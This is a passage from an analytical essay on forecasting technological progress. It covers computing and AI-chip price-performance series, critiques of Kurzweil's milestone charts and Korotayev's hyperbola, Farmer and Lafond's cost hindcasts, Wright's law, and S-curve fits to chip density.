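| | | after 1980 | 1.1 years |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | McCallum's processors, instructions | since the 1940s | 1.7 years |
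| | The same, floating-point operations | since the 1940s | 2.3 years |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs with benchmark scores and prices | 2000–05 | 1.5 years |
| | | 2005–15 | 3.4 years |
| | | 2015–22 | 21 years |

Kurzweil's answer to Tuomi therefore holds for the period from 1945 to about 2005. Lists compiled by different rules all show the price-performance of computing doubling every one to two and a half years, and frontier selection cannot explain that result in Nordhaus's data. The series do not support a single accelerating curve from 1900, and Nordhaus's decade-by-decade estimates don't show smooth acceleration after the war either. The doubling time lengthened from 18 months in 1945–55 to 20, 23 and then 39 months in 1975–85, before dropping to 11 months in the following decade. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown, which Sandberg and Bostrom also found in the 1970s and 1980s.

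The 21-year figure for recent CPUs depends heavily on one of the four benchmarks averaged to produce it. On that benchmark, which measures the time to finish a single floating-point task, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without it, the doubling time is just under eight years, still far longer than before.

Official statistics consistently show slower progress than Nordhaus's figures. Statistical agencies adjust computer prices for quality, usually by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature, such as memory or disk space, and then tracking the price of a fixed bundle of features. According to Nordhaus, the US government's index for computers and accessories fell by about 19% a year between 1969 and 2004, compared with 51% in his series for almost the same years. (These are logarithmic rates, equivalent to halving every 3.7 years and every 16 months.) He argued that the official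 method doesn't measure performance directly. He also pointed out that people increasingly pay for things other than computation. For example, a Dell computer sold for $809 in 2005 contained a processor that cost $218. This second reason explains little of the difference, because by his rough estimate, leaving out the other parts would change the yearly fall in price only from 45% to 48%.

### From general processors to AI chips

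Kurzweil's and Jurvetson's lines keep rising after CPU improvement slows because the charts switch to other chips. These include graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed to draw images and perform many simple calculations at once. Jurvetson's latest points also include chips designed for AI. Switching is legitimate if the buyer's task can run on the new chip, as neural network training can. A program that must run its steps one after another gains much less.

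Coyle and Hampton estimated that the price-performance of GPUs doubled every 2.1 years from 2006 to 2015 and every 3.7 years from 2015 to 2022. To combine GPUs with CPUs, they needed to know how much computing people did on each, but no such data existed. The overall rate of progress after 2015 therefore depends mostly on the share of use assumed for GPUs. The combined index doubles about every 16 years if that share reached 5% by 2022, and every 3.6 years if it reached 50%.

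The switch also changed what counts as an operation. Scientific programs usually need numbers of 32 or 64 bits, but neural networks can work with 16, 8 or even fewer, and a chip can perform many more operations per second on shorter numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations so that old and new chips can be compared, although this ignores the faster formats of newer chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the length of the numbers in bits, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same score.

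The choice can reverse a comparison. In 2016 Jurvetson cited Nvidia's Titan X graphics card, which performed 11 trillion 32-bit operations per second and cost $1,200, as a point exactly on the line. *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance* (2023), a blog post that defends Kurzweil's accelerating curve, gives a price of $30,603 for Nvidia's H100. A reply to the post puts the H100's general 32-bit speed at no more than 67 trillion operations per second, which is less per dollar than the Titan X.

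| Unit | Titan X, per dollar | H100, per dollar | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32-bit operations per second | 9.2 billion | 2.2 billion | 4 times worse |
| Operations × bits, as Epoch AI counts | 290 billion | 520 billion | 1.8 times better |
| 32-bit operations for the Titan X, 8-bit for the H100 | 9.2 billion | 129 billion | 14 times better |

The 14-fold gain in the last row comes from changing the unit between the two chips. It also relies on the H100's highest advertised speed, which assumes that half the numbers in certain calculations are zeros the chip can skip. The comparison puts the H100 at a disadvantage because it is a data-centre product with a very high profit margin and far more memory than a gaming card. But it shows how the line on a chart can keep rising if the person making it always uses the largest advertised number.

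The newest figures from Epoch AI avoid this problem and cover what buyers actually spent. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, performance per inflation-adjusted dollar grew by 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still gives the same rate. Growth was about 6% a year until mid-2024, after which performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. Nvidia's GB300, which began selling in volume in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also amounts to a doubling every 1.7 years.

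Switching from CPUs to GPUs and AI chips makes a very large difference. After 2015, the price-performance of CPUs had a doubling time of between 8 and 21 years. For 32-bit operations on GPUs the doubling time was 3.7 years, and for AI chips, measured in Epoch AI's unit, it was 1.7 years. These figures cover different periods, so precision and chip design do not explain the whole difference. The AI-chip rate is close to the long-run average since 1945, but much slower than the doubling every 11 months that Kurzweil's formula gave for 2023.

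Even this series depends on decisions about price. Google and Amazon design their own chips and get them from manufacturing partners at close to cost, while other companies pay Nvidia's margin. Epoch AI uses the price each owner pays, so Google's and Amazon's chips appear to provide more computing power per dollar than they would for an outside buyer. Peak speed also leaves out memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists a November 2026 analysis using an index that includes both. Total capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by this index, while capacity measured in 8-bit operations grew 2.6-fold. These figures are totals, not amounts per dollar, but the choice of measure would also affect a price series.

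### Whether paradigm shifts are a prediction

In Kurzweil's theory, each hardware technology follows an S-curve, and a new one takes over as the old one nears its limit, which he calls a paradigm shift. Stated this generally, the idea is almost impossible to refute, because slow growth can be explained by an old technology running out and fast growth by a new one arriving. The 2023 blog post is an example. Its author attributes the doubling times of two to three years in recent studies to the levelling off of the "GPU paradigm", and expects that a new paradigm may bring the curve back to its former path.

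The 2001 essay made riskier predictions. It said that Moore's law would end by 2019, that three-dimensional circuits would take over, and that growth would keep accelerating. Computing did keep getting cheaper after CPU improvement slowed, which counts in Kurzweil's favour, because extrapolating from CPUs alone would have been much too pessimistic. But the chips that took over are still silicon integrated circuits, the fifth technology on his chart, and most of their transistors still lie in a single layer. They gained speed from arranging the circuits differently and from using numbers with fewer bits. Jurvetson treats the moves from CPUs to GPUs and then to AI chips as further changes in the leading technology on the same curve. But companies redesign chips all the time, so if each of these moves counts as a paradigm shift, some redesign will always be available to explain a recovery.

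The historical dates only partly support the theory. Nordhaus's break in 1944 fits the arrival of vacuum tubes very well. But the next two changes, to transistors in the late 1950s and to microprocessors from 1971, came while growth was slowing, and growth did not accelerate until the mid-1980s, more than a decade after the first microprocessor. An S-curve can allow for this delay, since new technologies often start slowly, but a forecaster in 1975 could not have used it to predict when growth would recover or how fast it would be.

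Kurzweil's 2001 prediction of paradigm shifts specified a technology, a date and a growth rate, and the technology and growth rate turned out wrong. Without such details, appealing to paradigm shifts is mainly a way to explain away data that don't fit the curve. The blog post does give figures, extending the accelerating curve to predict a gain of roughly 1,000-fold between 2023 and 2030, compared with about tenfold from ordinary exponential growth. One reply noted that progress had slowed in Wikipedia's list of the cheapest machines, where successive hundredfold gains took 6, 9 and 11 years. In Epoch AI's series, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold between the first quarter of 2023 and the last quarter of 2025, compared with about eightfold on the accelerating curve. That series tracks average spending and could lag behind the best chip, but at 49% a year the gain from 2023 to 2030 would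 be about 16-fold.

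## Charts of historical milestones

Kurzweil's case for accelerating progress goes well beyond computers. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) plots about 20 events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, on a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean a time when machine intelligence will have profoundly changed human life, which he predicts for 2045. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event on the list. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie close to a straight line.

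In Kurzweil's list of milestones, life began about four billion years ago, and the next event, the first complex cells, came two billion years later. The World Wide Web came 14 years after the personal computer, which was about 30 years old when he wrote. In both cases, the gap to the next event is roughly half the earlier event's age. Any list with this property gives a straight line when the gaps are plotted against the ages. Kurzweil concluded that biological evolution led directly into technology and that both have accelerated continually, but a list can have this property for reasons unrelated to the pace of history.

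### Modis's canonical milestones

Kurzweil expected critics to say that he had picked the events to suit the line, so he added a second chart that combined 15 lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The chart showed the same trend with more scatter. Most of the data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster. Modis (2002), in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, had used 13 sets of milestones to estimate how fast the world's complexity was growing.

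Modis pooled 302 events, sorted them into time intervals that widen with age, and treated each cluster as one "canonical milestone". This gave 28 milestones from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it introduced multiplied by the time until the next milestone. If all milestones are equally important, the change ΔC introduced by each one is

ΔC = I / ΔT,

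where I is the common importance and ΔT is the gap to the next milestone. The formula turns shrinking gaps into growing change, but only because of the assumption of equal importance. Modis did not measure complexity separately.

Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, acknowledged that only 12 of the 15 lists were independent. One had no dates until he added them, and another consisted of his own guesses. The 12 independent lists heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class. Only Sagan's list covered the whole period with dates.

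Sagan's list also shows how a list's format can set the spacing of its events. His "cosmic calendar" compresses the history of the universe into one year, so a day stands for about 41 million years and a second for about 475 years. From 570 million to 210 million years ago, the listed events are 40 million years apart, or about one per calendar day. Over the last 5,000 years, they are 400 to 500 years apart, or about one per calendar second. Neither period shows any acceleration. The gaps shrink between the two periods because Sagan switched to a finer unit for recent history.

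Modis's pooling has a similar effect. His sixth milestone combines the first vertebrates, land plants, trees, insects, amphibians and reptiles, which by Sagan's dates took about 160 million years to appear. But the discovery of DNA's structure and the Internet, 45 years apart, belong to separate milestones. Kurzweil described the pooling as a way to remove noise from the lists, but pooling older events over longer intervals also tends to space the older milestones further apart.

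Large changes to the data barely affect the result. In the 2012 list, *Homo sapiens* appeared 555,000 years ago and people domesticated fire 325,000 years ago. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, moved fire back to 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* forward to about 267,000, which reversed their order. He also added 25 milestones suggested by ChatGPT and found the new results largely compatible with the old ones. This could mean the pattern is robust, or that almost any reasonable list would produce it.

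### Why the line comes out straight

Suppose that a list made in the year 2000 has events 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gaps between them are 500, 250 and 125 years, so each gap is half the age of the event before it. If τ is an event's age and g is the gap to the next event, then g = τ/2, and taking logarithms gives

log g = log τ − log 2.

This is a straight line on a chart with two logarithmic axes.

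The same thing happens for any list that thins out in proportion to age. If the number of listed events per year at age τ is k/τ, the typical gap is about one divided by that number:

g ≈ τ/k, so log g ≈ log τ − log k.

The constant k, which measures how detailed the list is, moves the line up or down but leaves its slope at 1. Such a list has as many events between 10 and 100 years ago as between 1 million and 10 million years ago. Anyone who lists the same number of events for each tenfold range of age will draw this line. The derivation does not use the actual pace of change, so that pace could have been constant.

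A short list of milestones that covers a very long period cannot depart far from the line. Modis's 28 milestones run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago, a factor of 3.1 billion in 27 steps. The number of milestones and the two end dates alone therefore require each milestone to be, on average, about 2.25 times as old as the next, which makes the typical gap 55% of the earlier milestone's age. Individual gaps can differ from the average, but the logarithmic axes hide much of the difference.

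Moving the present shows how to tell this artefact from real acceleration. The four events in the example happened in the years 1000, 1500, 1750 and 1875. The table gives each gap as a share of the earlier event's age, as seen from three different dates:

| Present | Gap from 1000 to 1500 | Gap from 1500 to 1750 | Gap from 1750 to 1875 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1900 | 56% | 63% | 83% |
| 2000 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
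| 2100 | 45% | 42% | 36% |

The events form a straight line only when measured from the year 2000, and a curve when measured from the other two dates. But someone in 2100 who chose milestones the same way would make a new list, with events in 1100, 1600, 1850 and 1975, and get a straight line again. If history really is accelerating towards a fixed date, lists made at different times should point to that date, whereas if the line comes from how people make lists, each list will point to roughly the time when its author lived.

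### Memory and the historian of 1525

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber offered a reason why lists might thin out in this way. He first presented his own series, in which the intervals between major developments halve as they approach 2040. It starts about 41,000 years before that date, with modern humans leaving Africa, and continues through agriculture, writing and printing to the personal computer. He allowed an error of about 10% in each date. He then warned that, having been born in 1963, he hoped to see the series converge and might have chosen events to fit that hope.

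His explanation is that people and societies give the same amount of memory to each doubling of age. The period between two and four lifetimes ago gets about as much space in history books as the period between four and eight, so recorded events thin out with age as the derivation requires. Schmidhuber imagined a historian in 1525 who noted the printing press in about 1444, the European rediscovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. If the intervals kept halving, history would converge around 1540. He pointed out that the historians behind Kurzweil's chart were all contemporaries and might share a bias.

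Modis raised this objection to his own work in 2012, after someone told him he should have included Facebook because it was as important as the Internet. He doubted that people a thousand years from now would know of either, and conceded that fading memory alone could explain his pattern. In 2025 he replied that the most important milestones would probably not be forgotten. He added that his forecasts depend mostly on the latest six milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, a period short enough for people to remember its great events.

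That is a fair answer to the worry about forgetting, but it does not address merging. His milestone for about 1900 combines electricity, radio, the telephone, the car, the aeroplane, Einstein and the First World War. A historian in 1920 could easily have counted these as several milestones, just as Modis separates the Internet from AI. The reply also means that the forecasts are based on a handful of points from about 500 years, although the pattern is said to span 700,000 years.

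### Drum, Kelly and Kurzweil on extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stops about 30 years before his book was published. In *The Singularity*, published in Washington Monthly, the blogger Kevin Drum accepted most of Kurzweil's case for intelligent machines but extended the chart's line to the month before he wrote. The extended line implied that world-changing inventions should by then be arriving about a week apart, and Drum asked why the singularity had not already happened.

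The writer Kevin Kelly took this further in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. He argued that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have put the singularity in 1800, and that a chart drawn when radio was invented or when the first cities appeared would also have put the singularity at that time.

Kelly's argument works only if Franklin makes his own list of milestones. With Modis's dates, the gap from writing to Greek democracy was about half of writing's age in 1800, but the gap from the Renaissance to the industrial revolution was 93% of the Renaissance's age, so Franklin's points would have bent away from a straight line. To straighten it, he would have had to add events between about 1460 and 1780 that Modis's list omits or merges, as a writer of his time probably would have. Kelly also treated a straight line on two logarithmic axes as exponential growth,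 but exponential growth plots as a straight line only when the time axis is linear.

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". He argued that a trend may be extended only if it is straight on a linear time axis and there is reason to think the growth can continue. He meant the milestone charts to show only that evolution and technology had accelerated in the past. He also said his singularity does not require infinite growth, because each doubling matters more as the numbers get larger. When the early Internet doubled from 10,000 to 20,000 nodes, only a few thousand scientists cared, but a doubling from 10 million to 20 million affected far more people.

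Kurzweil is right that the chart cannot be extended into the future. The present has an age of zero, and zero has no logarithm, so a logarithmic axis of age never reaches the present. But Drum had extended the line only through dates that had already passed. If the line described a real regularity, it should have held for those 30 years too. With this reply, Kurzweil gives up the chart as a forecast and keeps it as evidence of past acceleration, but the derivation shows that a straight line is weak evidence of that as well.

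The derivation doesn't show that the pace of change was constant. Technology plainly changed faster in the twentieth century than in the Stone Age, and measured series such as Nordhaus's computing prices can show acceleration without a list of great events. The chart adds very little to that evidence.

### Korotayev's hyperbola

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, argued that the milestones follow a more exact law than Kurzweil had noticed. He replaced the gap between events with its inverse, the number of milestones per year, and fitted a curve to Modis's list:

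y = 2.054 / (2029 − t),

where y is the rate and t is the calendar year. This is a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas an exponential never does. The rate was about one milestone per thousand years in AD 29 and one per hundred years in 1829. When the rate doubles, the speed at which it is rising goes up fourfold. The fit had an R² of 0.999.

Korotayev then repeated the analysis on a list by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, who had worked in Moscow without knowing of Modis. The two men had no source in common, and only one event had roughly the same name and date in both lists. Yet the curve for Panov's list had nearly the same shape, with a constant of 1.886 and a date of 2027. Korotayev took the agreement as evidence of a real law of development. However, he thought the pace of change would probably start to slow around 2027, and he did not expect a runaway.

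Apart from the date, Korotayev's equation matches the halving example. If every gap is half the time remaining, the rate is 2 divided by the time remaining, and Korotayev found 2.054 and 1.886 in place of the 2. A list that includes fewer events the further back it goes would also give a hyperbola that ends close to the present. Panov used separate sources, which rules out copying, but both men were looking back from about the year 2000, so they could have shared the habit that Schmidhuber described. This explanation is more plausible because they disagreed over which events mattered, yet their different events gave the same curve.

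The R² is no more decisive here than in other trend fits, because on logarithmic axes covering eight powers of ten, points that typically missed the line by a factor of two would still give an R² of about 0.98. The date of 2029 is also much less certain than the fit suggests. Moving the end point from 2000 to 2029 lengthens the time back to the invention of agriculture by less than 0.3%, but the time back to an event in 1950 by 58%. The date therefore depends almost entirely on the last few milestones, where the choice of events is most open to dispute.

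Korotayev cited a third curve, published by the physicist Heinz von Foerster in 1960, which describes the growth of world population and becomes infinite around 2027. Population is better evidence of past hyperbolic growth than milestones are, because people counted or estimated it, whereas they chose the milestones from a list of great events. But population growth slowed in the twentieth century, which shows that such a curve can fail well before the date when it becomes infinite.

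### Rules that would make the chart a test

One way to test the two explanations is to collect chronologies written in, say, 1600, 1750 and 1900, fit the same curve to each, and compare the dates on which the curves converge. Dates close to 2030 in every case would be remarkable evidence for Korotayev, while dates that shifted with when the chronologies were written would support Schmidhuber. Modis and Panov both relied on modern sources, which cannot separate the two explanations.

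Modis's list of milestones can also be tested by the forecasts he based on it. He calculated that an exponential trend would bring new milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and one every six days by 2022. He preferred an S-curve, which put the next milestone in 2033. In 2012 he saw no obvious candidate for the milestone due in 2009, and in 2025 he counted AI, dated to 2023, as the next one after the Internet. By his count, the exponential forecast failed badly and the S-curve forecast was ten years too late.

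Modis decided which events counted as milestones, which makes predictions from the trend hard to test. Korotayev's equation, applied step by step from the Internet in 1995, implies milestones in about 2012, 2020, 2024 and late 2026. A defender could cite deep learning for 2012 and mRNA vaccines for 2020, while a critic could reject both as much less important than the Internet. Without an agreed definition of a milestone, neither could show that the other was wrong.

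A usable rule for choosing milestones would define them by a threshold that does not depend on their age, apply the same level of detail to every period, and specify how to date an event and when to merge two events into one. Someone who didn't know the hypothesis should compile the list, and the forecast should include the next dates and who will judge them. In his replies to Drum and Kelly, Kurzweil pointed to a chart that comes closer to this standard. It shows how long technologies such as the telephone, television and mobile phone took to reach mass use, which he defines in his book as adoption by a quarter of the population in advanced countries. Each adoption time is measured for a single technology, so it doesn't change when somebody adds another event to the list. Someone still has to choose the technologies, and the method covers only the past century or two, since no such threshold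 applies to the first mammals or the invention of writing.

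## Forecasting from past data: hindcasts and tests of curve shape

Prices are a better test of exponential trends than milestones because checking a price forecast doesn't require deciding which events were important. Farmer and Lafond collected yearly costs for dozens of technologies and ran thousands of hindcasts, each using a few years of past data to forecast later costs that were already known.

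### The 6,391 hindcasts

They began with 66 technologies, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, and chose them mainly because figures were available. They then dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount. The remaining 53 include transistors, hard disks, polystyrene, beer and milk.

Each hindcast used six consecutive years of costs. Farmer and Lafond averaged the five yearly changes in the logarithm of the cost and assumed that this average would continue. (The average depends only on the first and last of the six costs, because the others cancel out.) They did this from every possible starting year and for every horizon up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts to check.

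Only four of the 53 technologies in the test are computing hardware (transistors, DRAM, hard disks and laser diodes), while 39 are chemicals or metals. Technologies with longer records also contribute more hindcasts. Judging by the lengths of the series, US milk alone accounts for 1,270 hindcasts, and the four kinds of hardware together for about 1,000. Farmer and Lafond got much the same results when they gave every technology equal weight, and again when they used a random half of the technologies. But the study is mainly evidence about industrial costs in general, so conclusions about computing have to be drawn largely from other technologies.

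### Why errors accumulate

People usually fit an exponential trend as a fixed line with random errors around it:

y(t) = y₀ + μt + e(t),

where y is the logarithm of the cost, μ is the average yearly change, or drift, and e(t) is that year's error. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift instead:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t),

where n(t) is that year's surprise. Suppose a shortage pushes a price 20% above its trend. With a fixed line, the best forecast for next year is back on the line, as if the shortage had never happened. In the random walk, next year's forecast starts from the higher price, and later surprises add to the earlier ones.

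Let K be the typical size of a yearly surprise, which Farmer and Lafond call the volatility. After τ years the accumulated surprises have a variance of τK². The forecaster also has to estimate the drift from m yearly changes, and the estimate is typically wrong by K/√m a year. Over τ years that grows to τK/√m, which adds a variance of τ²K²/m. The volatility is unknown too, and an estimate from a handful of changes is often too low. Allowing for all three gives the expected squared error in units of the estimated volatility:

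E[(error / K̂)²] = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m).

Here E is the average over many forecasts, the error is the actual logarithm of the cost minus the forecast logarithm, K̂ is the volatility estimated from the same m changes, and τ is the number of years ahead. The formula requires m > 3. Dividing by K̂ puts the errors for milk, whose cost changes steadily, and DRAM, whose cost changes erratically, on the same scale, so one test can combine them.

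The actual errors grew with the horizon almost exactly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond attributed the difference to autocorrelation, meaning that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They added a parameter for how much of one year's surprise carries over into the next. A value of 0.63 matched the errors at all horizons, whereas zero clearly did not.

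When they measured the carry-over directly in each series, it averaged only about 0.25, but they chose 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the observed ones. Adjusting one number gives little freedom to fit more than 6,000 forecasts, but it means the hindcasts no longer independently test the width of the error range.

Forecast errors shrank as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, by about as much as expected if each technology's drift stays the same for decades. At the longest horizons, progress tended to be slower than forecast. Up to 11 years ahead, this bias could easily be chance, and beyond that the evidence for it comes from fewer technologies.

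### A ten-year forecast for transistors

Transistor prices had a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24 over 38 years. At that drift, they halved about every 17 months, and the central forecast for ten years ahead is a fall of e^(0.50 × 10), or about 148-fold.

With m = 5 and τ = 10, the bracket in the formula is 10 + 100/5 = 30. The volatility of 0.24 comes from the whole record, so it can count as known, and the factor (m − 1)/(m − 3) drops out. The typical error is then

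0.24 × √30 = 1.31,

and e^1.31 is about 3.7. The price should therefore fall between 40-fold and 550-fold about two-thirds of the time. A forecaster who had only the five changes, and happened to estimate the volatility at 0.24, would have to keep the extra factor of 2, and the typical error would be 6.4-fold.

Two-thirds of the 30 comes from not knowing the slope, and a longer record reduces that part. Autocorrelation works in the other direction:

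| Yearly changes used | Typical error without autocorrelation | With a carry-over of 0.63 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 3.7-fold | 5.5-fold |
| 16 | 2.6-fold | 3.6-fold |
| 37 (the whole record) | 2.4-fold | 3.2-fold |

So even with nearly four decades of data and a trend that does continue, a forecaster should expect to miss the price ten years ahead by a factor of about three. Such a forecast is still useful when the price is expected to change 148-fold.

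Transistors were an easy case for forecasting. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster also improve less steadily, and their fitted line gives a volatility of about 0.40 for a technology with the transistor's drift, but the actual figure was 0.24. DRAM was typical, with a drift of −0.45 and a volatility of 0.38.

Farmer and Lafond also forecast future solar module prices. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and would cost about $0.15 in 2030 if the 10% yearly fall continued. They put the chance that the 2030 price would be above the 2013 level at roughly 5%. Even with data on 33 yearly changes, their formula gives a wide 95% range for 2030, from about $0.02 to $1.18.

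### Time or production

In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of building aircraft, proposed that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. This is Wright's law. If x is the logarithm of the total number of units ever made, then

y = a + ωx,

where ω is negative. For solar modules ω is about −0.38. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the price by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, which is a fall of 23%.

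Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, while an exponential trend predicts it from the date alone. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared these two formulas and four others in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, but the exponential trend was almost as accurate and fell behind mainly at long horizons. A formula based on yearly rather than cumulative output did worse at short horizons. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

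Nordhaus, the economist who compiled the long series of computing prices, combined time and cumulative production in a single equation. This was another case of overfitting. The equation fitted past data well but gave such large and erratic errors on later data that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, repeated the comparison on 51 technologies with the random-walk method. They supplied Wright's law with the true future production, which a real forecaster would not know. Even with this advantage, its errors were only slightly smaller, and when one forecast was far off, the other was usually off in the same direction.

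The reason is simple algebra, which Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979. If cumulative production grows exponentially, then x = x₀ + rt, and Wright's law becomes

y = (a + ωx₀) + ωrt.

This is an exponential trend with drift μ = ωr, where μ is the logarithmic rate of change of the price and r is that of cumulative production. For transistors, cumulative production grew at a rate of 0.58 a year while the price fell at 0.50, so ω should be −0.50/0.58 = −0.86, which is close to the direct estimate of −0.85.

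The two laws can be told apart only if production grows irregularly, and most of that irregularity disappears when production is added up into a cumulative total. If output grows by about 10% a year, with random variation of 10 percentage points, the growth of the cumulative total varies by only about 2 points. Lafond and colleagues derived this smoothing mathematically and found it in their data.

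The difference matters for any attempt to change the trend. If production causes costs to fall, a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them, and a slump in chip sales would slow the progress of chips. If costs fall with time regardless of production, neither would have much effect. The correlation between production and costs can't show which explanation is right, because falling prices also increase sales. Lafond and colleagues say that nobody has established the causal link, and they cite research that found exponential improvement even where experience, measured by patents, did not grow exponentially.

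### Technologies that did not improve

Dropping 13 technologies limits what the hindcasts can show. Farmer and Lafond tested each technology for improvement over its whole record, including the years the hindcasts were supposed to predict, which a real forecaster could not have done. Their results measure how far forecasts miss for technologies that turned out to improve, but not the risk of choosing a technology that doesn't improve.

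Nuclear power is the clearest example among the 13. It entered commercial use in the 1950s, at about the same time as solar cells, and an investor then had no price history to distinguish them by. Solar modules later became more than 2,000 times cheaper. The cost of nuclear electricity roughly doubled or tripled, and for several decades expert forecasts of its cost in the United States were too low by about a factor of three. Crude oil, petrol, maize and gas pipelines were also excluded. Adjusted for inflation, coal costs about as much as it did in 1890.

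The 66 technologies were not a random sample either. Many of the series come from published studies of cost curves, and people are more likely to publish a curve if it falls. Lafond and colleagues, who used almost the same data, warn of a strong sample bias for this reason.

Farmer and Lafond reply to sceptics that the trends for several of their 53 technologies did change, and that their results include the forecast errors from those changes. This is a fair reply for a technology with a long record of improvement, such as computing hardware, but a much weaker one for a new measure that has risen for only a few years.

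### The speed curve

Transport speed also had a long record, and in 1953 the US Air Force Office of Scientific Research plotted the speeds of the fastest vehicles and extended the curve. The extended curve reached orbital speed in 1957, the year the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. The Technium's *Was Moore's Law Inevitable?* presents this as a case of trend extrapolation beating expert opinion. This is partly fair, because shortly after Sputnik the director of a leading planetarium still expected the first trip to the Moon around 2000.

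In 1961 G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer, extended the same curve further in an essay now online as *How to Think a Science Fiction Story* (Stine, 2011). The curve bent upwards even on a logarithmic axis, so he concluded that it would become vertical and that people would travel at almost infinite speed by 1982. He worried that this was too conservative. He used other curves to predict that anyone born after 2000 would live forever, barring accidents, and that by 1981 one person would control as much energy as the Sun produces.

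The airspeed record for aircraft rose by 16 mph a year until 1956, when a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the pace to 129 mph a year, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records*. Another 20 years at that pace would have added almost 2,600 mph to the record. But the record set in 1976 by the SR-71 reconnaissance plane was only 2,193 mph in total, according to the defence website 19FortyFive. It is the last record on AI Impacts' list.

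The same curve therefore gave an excellent forecast four years ahead and an absurd one 21 years ahead. Nothing in the data up to 1961 showed that the longer forecast would fail. American railways are a slower example. Track length doubled every decade for 60 years, according to The Technium. In 1890 a reasonable enthusiast could have projected hundreds of millions of kilometres of track within a century, but the country ended up with fewer than 400,000.

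A random walk with constant drift has no ceiling, so its error range accounts for the possibility that a trend will stop only to the extent that the sample contains trends that stopped. The shape of the curve therefore matters as much as its slope.

### Waves in chip density

Burg and Ausubel (2021), in *Moore’s Law revisited through Intel chip density*, argued that chip progress never followed a smooth exponential. They measured transistors per square millimetre, because the number of transistors per chip also rises when chips get larger. In their data, density doubled every 33 months from 1973 and chip area every 8.3 years. Together, these rates double the number of transistors per chip about every 25 months.

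They kept the densest chip of each year from 1959 to 2013, first from Fairchild and then from Intel, and fitted three kinds of curve to the logarithm of density. They compared the curves using the corrected Akaike information criterion (AICc), a score that falls as the fit gets closer and rises with extra parameters, so lower is better.

| Curve | AICc |
| --- | --- |
| Two exponentials, doubling every 17 months and then every 33 months | −26 |
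| Two S-curves, with midpoints in 1979 and 2008 | −40 |
| Six S-curves | −46 |

In the version with six waves, density typically rose at least tenfold in about six years and then hardly changed for three years or more. This pattern is plausible because manufacturers introduce new production methods in steps and need time to earn back the investment.

The comparison is weaker evidence against exponential growth than it appears. Burg and Ausubel rejected the exponentials partly because the data stayed on one side of the fitted line for years at a time, with every point since 1999 above it. But exponential growth with shocks that accumulate (a random walk with drift) can also stay on one side of a fixed line for years. They did not test this model, so their result counts only against exponential growth with independent errors around a line. Their software also searched the data for steep rises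 followed by flat stretches and used these as starting points for the waves. A penalty for extra parameters only partly corrects for this search.

Burg and Ausubel ran no hindcasts, and their fitted ceiling would have made a poor forecast. The version with two S-curves levels off at about 10 million transistors per square millimetre, while Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, has about 98 million (80 billion on 814 square millimetres). This doesn't refute their account, since they expected a further wave and the H100 isn't one of the Intel chips they studied, but it does show that a close fit to past waves is little help in predicting the next one. Their own projection, an S-curve drawn through the midpoints of the six waves, has density levelling off after one or two more waves, and they call it speculative. Checking the original series is difficult because Intel stopped publishing the necessary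 figures in 2014.

### When an exponential becomes an S-curve

Modis, whose milestones appeared in Kurzweil's chart, goes further and argues that natural growth is never exponential for long. In his standard model, growth is proportional both to what a process has already achieved and to what remains. Growth therefore slows as the remainder shrinks. The solution is the logistic curve

X(t) = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀))),

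where M is the ceiling, a sets the steepness and t₀ is the date at which X reaches half of M.

Long before t₀ the curve is almost identical to the exponential M·e^(a(t − t₀)). If the process has reached a share p of its ceiling, the exponential is too high by p/(1 − p) of the current level. At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which Modis considers large enough for anyone to notice. (He describes the gap as a share of the ceiling, but his figures are shares of the current level.)

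The next table applies this to a quantity that has been doubling every two years.

| Share of the ceiling reached today | Gap from the exponential today | Growth over the next 10 years | Growth over the next 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
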